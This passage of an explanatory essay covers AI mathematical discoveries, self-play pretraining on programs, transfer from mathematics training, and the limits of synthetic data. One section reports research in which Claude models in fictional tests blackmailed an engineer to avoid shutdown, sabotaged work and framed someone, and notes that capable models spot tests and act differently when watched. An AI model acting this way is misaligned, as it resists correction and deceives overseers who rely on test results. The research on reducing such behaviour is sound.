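because an expert without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. The first hint for the unit distance problem is to look for a counterexample, which is nominally one bit. It is worth more than that in practice, because almost everyone believed the conjecture. Gowers guesses that the full set of hints is short, and that the proof of a related conjecture by Larry Guth and Nets Katz would need a much longer one.

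On this measure, more searching helps most with proofs that need few hints, because every extra bit of hints needed doubles the number of possibilities. Using 10,000 agents instead of one would make up for only about 13 bits if they searched blindly. To find a proof that needs many more hints, a model has to be good at judging which approaches are promising.

The later results are harder to explain as patient recombination. Moshkovitz at first called the code in the Unique Games proof "alien craziness", but after several weeks of study she described it as "Hadamard with a noise test", which relates it to a standard code. The code could therefore be a recombination after all, but her later description doesn't show that the idea was easy to find, because people also understand new ideas by relating them to old ones. The link between multiplying matrices and finding repeats in a list is similarly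 unexpected, though both problems were familiar.

None of these proofs clearly refutes Zahavy, because they all answer questions people had already asked, in terms they had already defined. Inventing a code to prove a stated conjecture is different from inventing a concept such as a number field, which changes what mathematicians study. Gowers expects AI to soon become good at building theories and asking interesting questions, but solving a list of open problems doesn't test those abilities.

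There is also no quick way to score a new concept. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel and Sanderson, a mathematics educator, discuss how it can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough was valuable. A proof checker can reward a model for a correct proof within seconds, so current training methods suit proofs much better than concepts.

### Testing with earlier text

A cleaner test of originality would use a model trained only on text from before a discovery. If a model trained on nothing written after 1904 arrived at special relativity, it could not have copied the theory from Einstein. Failure would be harder to interpret, because much less text survives from before 1905 than current models train on, so the model might be too weak.

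Recent discoveries allow a rough version of this test with a strong model. In November 2026, a study in the journal PNAS found that GPT-5.5 Pro could reproduce the unit distance result on its own in eight attempts, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*. The mathematician Noga Alon had already tried this model when he wrote his comments on the proof in May, so its original training data probably didn't contain the proof. If so, a second model found the idea from the earlier literature, and the first success was not just a rare accident. But the researchers who chose the problem already knew that a model could solve it, while the mathematicians who had spent decades on it didn't know this.

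## What carries over from synthetic data, and what must come from the world?

Synthetic data can teach a model patterns that help it with completely different kinds of data, but it can't teach facts that nobody has recorded. Most of the discoveries described so far were in mathematics and computer science, where a program can check the answers. Most subjects have no such program, so it matters whether training in subjects that have one also helps in subjects that don't.

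### Learning from programs alone

The cleanest test used no natural data in training. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) started from two networks with random parameters, a generator and a learner. The generator writes short programs, a computer runs them, and the learner tries to predict their output one byte at a time. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, which can stand for a character, part of a pixel's colour or a moment of sound.

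The programming language has eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts, but in principle it can express any computation. Every string of instructions runs, so even an untrained generator produces programs that run. One program from the experiment adds 1 to a memory cell, then repeatedly outputs the cell's value and adds 2, which gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on.

Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict. But a program can make its output harder to predict just by inserting random bytes. They chose a different reward after trying several in small experiments:

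r = |Σ gᵢ Pᵢ dᵢ|.

Here dᵢ is how much the learner's i-th parameter has changed since halfway through its training so far, gᵢ is how strongly the new output would push on that parameter, and Pᵢ is a weight from the training algorithm. For example, suppose a learner has two parameters, both with weight 1, and only the first has changed, by 3. An output that pushes on the first parameter with strength 2 earns 6, and one that pushes only on the second earns nothing. An output that the learner already predicts perfectly doesn't push on either parameter, so it also earns nothing. The researchers expect random bytes to earn little, because they push in directions unrelated to what the learner has been learning.

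They then tested the learner on natural data and fitted its loss with the formula

L = E + A / Cᵇ,

where C is the amount of computation, E is a floor, and b determines how fast the loss approaches it. For web text, b was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removes about 25 percent of the loss above the floor. The table compares these exponents with published ones for models trained directly on similar data:

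| Data | Self-play on programs | Training on similar data |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048 to 0.099 |
| Small images | 0.145 | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 0.260 | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| Code in the language C | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01 to 0.06 |

These exponents measure how fast predictions improve, not how good they are. The floor on the loss should be higher for a learner that has never trained on the kind of data it is predicting. A high exponent may mean that the loss quickly reached a high floor, which could explain the odd result for DNA.

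A learner that has never seen English can still use the part of a document it has already read. If the name "Ostrava" has appeared once, a learner that picked up copying from programs can complete the name when it next sees "Ostr". Cowsik and colleagues tested this ability with simple puzzles. Given enough examples, the learner could almost always reverse a string or recall which items were paired. To add two numbers, it needed about four examples to get the lower half of the answer's binary digits right and about eight to get the upper half right.

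### Random programs and artificial grammars

Learners improved much more slowly when the researchers drew programs at random from the same language. None of 164 million random programs produced the Fibonacci numbers or the powers of a number, while the self-play generator had found both by round 512. New networks trained on the generator's later programs predicted text, sounds and images better than those trained on its earlier ones, and the later programs also had higher epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure.

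Artificial grammars were a stronger competitor to self-play. These are sets of rules that produce nested patterns, somewhat like clauses within a sentence. Training on them worked better for human text and code, but worse for images, music and speech. So people who know that a model will work with language can still design better data for it than this generator found.

All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so the results may not hold for models thousands of times larger. Natural data also had some influence, because the researchers chose settings such as the learning rate by checking how well the networks predicted web text and human DNA. They chose the settings for random programs in the same way, so this doesn't explain why self-play did better than random programs. They didn't use images or sound to choose settings, so the results on those are less affected.

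Self-play can also give ordinary training a head start. Networks that began with parameters from self-play stopped improving on images after 421 million tokens, compared with 588 million for those that began with random parameters. For sound, the figures were 320 million and 496 million. But most of the difference in quality had disappeared by the end of training, and the comparison leaves out the computation used for self-play.

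### Two kinds of data in one equation

Programs can teach universal structure, meaning patterns such as copying, recursion and composition that recur across many kinds of data. They can't teach contingent information, such as the name of a town. Cowsik and colleagues separate the two in a formula for the loss:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D_c^β + C / D_u^γ.

N is the number of parameters, D_c the amount of contingent information available to the model, and D_u the amount of universal structure. The other letters are constants, including C, which earlier stood for computation. Self-play increases only D_u, so the third term stays the same.

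For example, suppose the first two terms add up to 1.0 bit per byte, the contingent term is 0.7 and the universal term starts at 1.6. If self-play halves the universal term twice, the loss falls from 3.3 to 2.5 and then to 2.1. More self-play can bring the loss close to 1.7 but never below, because only data from the world can reduce the contingent term. Taken literally, the formula makes the contingent term infinite for a model with no contingent information. In practice, the term stays finite because the learner gets a little of this information from the part of each document it has already read.

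When a model trains on human text, both D_c and D_u grow, and the term that shrinks more slowly eventually determines the exponent. Because self-play produced similar exponents, Cowsik and colleagues cautiously suggest that universal structure may account for an important part of what models gain from more natural data. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiment assumes the formula and doesn't test it. The published exponents also come from different models and datasets, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

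Earlier work makes the basic effect more credible. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) passed random characters through neural networks with random parameters, often several times, and trained other networks to predict the result. Random characters contain no patterns for a network to learn, but after this processing some characters and sequences recur.

Bloem's networks predicted Wikipedia, a German book and computer code much better than chance, and larger networks did better. They also beat a simple method that predicts each character from up to five characters before it. But they failed at some very simple tasks, such as repeating six random digits backwards, so the patterns they had learned were far from universal.

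When trained further on Wikipedia or the code of the Linux operating system, one of these networks needed about a million fewer passages to reach about the same quality as a network that started from random parameters. But it had already trained on some 20 million synthetic passages. The method therefore saves human text but uses more computation, which is worthwhile mainly if many later models can start from the same network.

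### Does practising mathematics help with other subjects?

Large language models have already learned a great deal of universal structure from human text, so a more practical test for them is whether training on problems with checkable answers helps with other work. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 reasoning models. Most that had become good at mathematics did not improve as much on other tasks. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually carried over more of their gains than models trained to imitate written solutions, which often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

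These models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also trained Qwen3-14B-Base with both methods on the same mathematics problems. In one version, it imitated correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. In the other, it wrote its own solutions and earned a reward for correct answers. The table shows average scores on three groups of four tests:

| Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning needed |
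|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but its four separate scores average 51.0.)

Much of the improvement in other reasoning comes from a single test of planning, on which the model's score rose from 10.7 to 68.6 with imitation and to 65.4 with reinforcement learning. Without that test, the average rose from 36.6 to only 37.5 with imitation, but to 46.2 with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on mathematics therefore carried over to other reasoning much more than imitation did.

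Some of the changes probably reflect how the model presented its answers. After imitation, it scored 1.7 percent on a test of simple questions about a passage. A model that can solve competition mathematics has probably not lost the ability to read, so it may have stopped replying in the form the test required. Reinforcement learning changed the model's output less than imitation did, and in mathematics it mainly affected connecting words such as "But" and "So", which may explain why the model kept its other abilities.

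The sizes of the gains fit the distinction between structure and facts. After reinforcement learning, the model improved by 15.1 points on graduate-level science questions but by only 2.6 on a test of medical knowledge and reasoning. A model that practices mathematics can get better at using the facts it has, but it can't learn which drugs interact that way.

R-Zero and Absolute Zero improved in subjects they hadn't practised, which also suggests that some ability carries over. But SPICE did best at general reasoning when its questions came from general documents, so subject matter still counts. All these tests have answers that a program can mark, so they don't show whether practice in mathematics would help a model interpret a treaty or comfort a friend.

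### Can synthetic documents shape conduct?

Developers also use synthetic text to influence how a model behaves, and they need the effect to reach situations that the text doesn't describe. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several kinds of synthetic data to correct this. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 gave in to temptation in three such scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

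| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of these explanations | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like those in the test. In these conversations, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only helps them think it through, so the model couldn't have learned the right action by copying. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader set of automated tests. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different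 situations.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories weren't written to resemble the tests. Smaller Claude models trained on such documents kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning.

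People supplied the principles, and the synthetic data applied them to many situations, much as rephrasing presents the facts on a web page in many forms. A model drafted the advice, then rewrote each reply using the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, almost as high as without any advice.

Anthropic is less optimistic about such training in general. Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues chose their best methods from many attempts, several of which had little effect, and tested them on older models in a limited set of situations. They also don't fully understand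 why the successful methods worked.

The test scenarios are synthetic too, and a model may behave differently if it notices. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that more capable models are better at spotting made-up data and obstacles that seem designed to test them. Surprisingly, models that often reasoned about the test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was informative, but researchers could only discover the difference in behavior by observing real use.

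### What synthetic data cannot supply

If nobody has recorded how deep a village well is, a model can estimate the depth from nearby wells but can't check the estimate. Writing the estimate into a thousand synthetic documents would only make the next model more confident in it.

The result of an experiment that nobody has run is similar, except that a good theory can sometimes predict it. About 11 percent of OpenAI's protein designs attached to their targets. For a design with this chance of success, a laboratory test supplies on average

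−0.11 log₂ 0.11 − 0.89 log₂ 0.89 ≈ 0.5 bits

of information about whether it works. A sufficiently accurate simulation could make the test unnecessary, but researchers would first have to compare the simulation with real experiments to know that it was accurate.

Facts also go out of date. If 2 percent of shops change their opening hours each month, a list that is accurate today will be wrong for about 38 percent of them in two years, because 0.98²⁴ is about 0.62. A model trained on the old list can predict that many of its entries are now wrong, but not which ones. Synthetic text based on that list repeats the old hours.

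People's preferences are harder to classify, because the human record contains a lot of evidence about them. A model may predict fairly well what most people like. But suppose a town has to choose between a bridge and a clinic, and the model estimates that 60 percent of residents favour the bridge when the true figure is 45 percent. If the council has the model simulate 10,000 residents' answers, the result will almost certainly fall within about a point of 60 percent, because more simulated answers reduce random variation but not the model's own error. A random sample of 100 real residents would typically be off by about 5 points, rather than 15.

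### Sutton and Javed's argument

Richard Sutton makes a stronger version of this point in a 2026 podcast interview, reported in The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data …*. He says, "There's no way we can have synthetic data for other people's minds", and adds that any simulation of the physical world captures only a microscopic part of it.

Sutton and Khurram Javed call the underlying idea the "big world hypothesis", which Javed presented in Amii's *AI Seminar* (2023). It holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so neither can represent it exactly. According to Sequoia Capital's summary, they conclude that agents must continuously update their approximations. Because an agent can't learn everything about the world in advance, Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from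 their own experience.

A simulator needs updates from the world because small errors can compound. If a simulator tracking a rolling ball starts with an error of 1 millimetre, and that error grows by 10 percent at every step, it reaches about 12 centimetres after 50 steps and about 14 metres after 100. A camera that measures the ball's position to within 1 millimetre every 20 steps would keep the error below 7 millimetres. Repeating the simulation wouldn't help, because every run would contain the same error.

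But the hypothesis doesn't show that synthetic data is a mistake. A simulator can leave out almost everything and still be useful, if what it omits hardly affects the answer. Someone planning a factory's production needs to know how long each machine takes, not what colour it is. Sutton's own proposal also includes a kind of simulation. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes agents that learn models of the world and use them to plan, by working out what might happen before they act. The difference is that experience keeps correcting these models.

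In some fields, a program can capture everything that matters to the answer. A proof checker applies the rules of formal mathematics exactly, and AlphaZero and AlphaGeometry both learned without any data from the world. KataGo's weakness shows that an exact simulator doesn't guarantee good training, but that weakness didn't come from a lack of information about the world.

Sutton's second objection is that somebody has to decide what synthetic data to generate, which brings back the human judgement he wants to remove from AI. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods that use more computation tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. Cowsik and colleagues present their experiment as an extension of this lesson to training data, since the generator learns which programs to write. But people still designed the reward and chose the settings, so the experiment reduces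 the role of human judgement without removing it.

### Subjects without a reliable verifier

Sutton's argument applies best to subjects in which a program can't settle whether an answer is good. Something in the world often provides evidence eventually, but it may be slow, costly or hard to interpret:

| Task | What could check the result | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a formal statement | A proof checker | Whether the statement expresses what its author meant |
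| Write a program | Tests | Cases that nobody tested |
| Design a protein | A laboratory experiment | Effects elsewhere in the body |
| Recommend a treatment | The patient's later health | What would have happened without it |
| Write a letter of condolence | The recipient's reaction | How another recipient would react |

A developer can use a trained model as the judge, but the selected answers will tend to be ones it overrates. Suppose the judge's score is an answer's true quality plus an error, and that quality and error follow normal distributions with the same spread. If the developer keeps the highest-scoring of a thousand answers, on average half of its lead over a typical answer comes from better quality and half from the judge's error. Generating a million answers would raise the top score, but half of the lead would still be error.

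Conduct also lacks a reliable verifier. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on example conversations in which the AI resisted temptation, then tried keeping the conversations that a reward model scored highly instead. The second method reduced misbehaviour even less than the first. They think the reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations. They made more progress by using human-written principles to improve the replies.

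### What experiments and users can add

Some contingent information is already in text that models haven't read. The Next Web reports that AI companies have been buying second-hand books and cutting them up to scan their text. They prefer books from before 2022 because later writing may come from a model. A scanned book can give a model facts it lacked without anyone making a new measurement.

Experiments can reveal more when computation helps to choose them. Suppose a machine has 64 possible faults, all equally likely. Checking them one at a time could take 63 tests. If a model can work out what each fault would do, it may be able to choose tests that each rule out half of the remaining faults, so six would be enough. The model can compute the predictions and choose the tests, but it still needs the machine for the results, each of which provides one bit of information. In practice, tests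 rarely divide the possibilities so evenly, and the true fault may not be on the list.

People who use a model supply information without a planned experiment. They mention recent events, describe local conditions and reveal what they want. They can also report what happened when they followed the model's advice, which is close to the grounded reward that Silver and Sutton propose. But some people never report back, and those who do may not be typical. Developers also need permission to use the information users provide.
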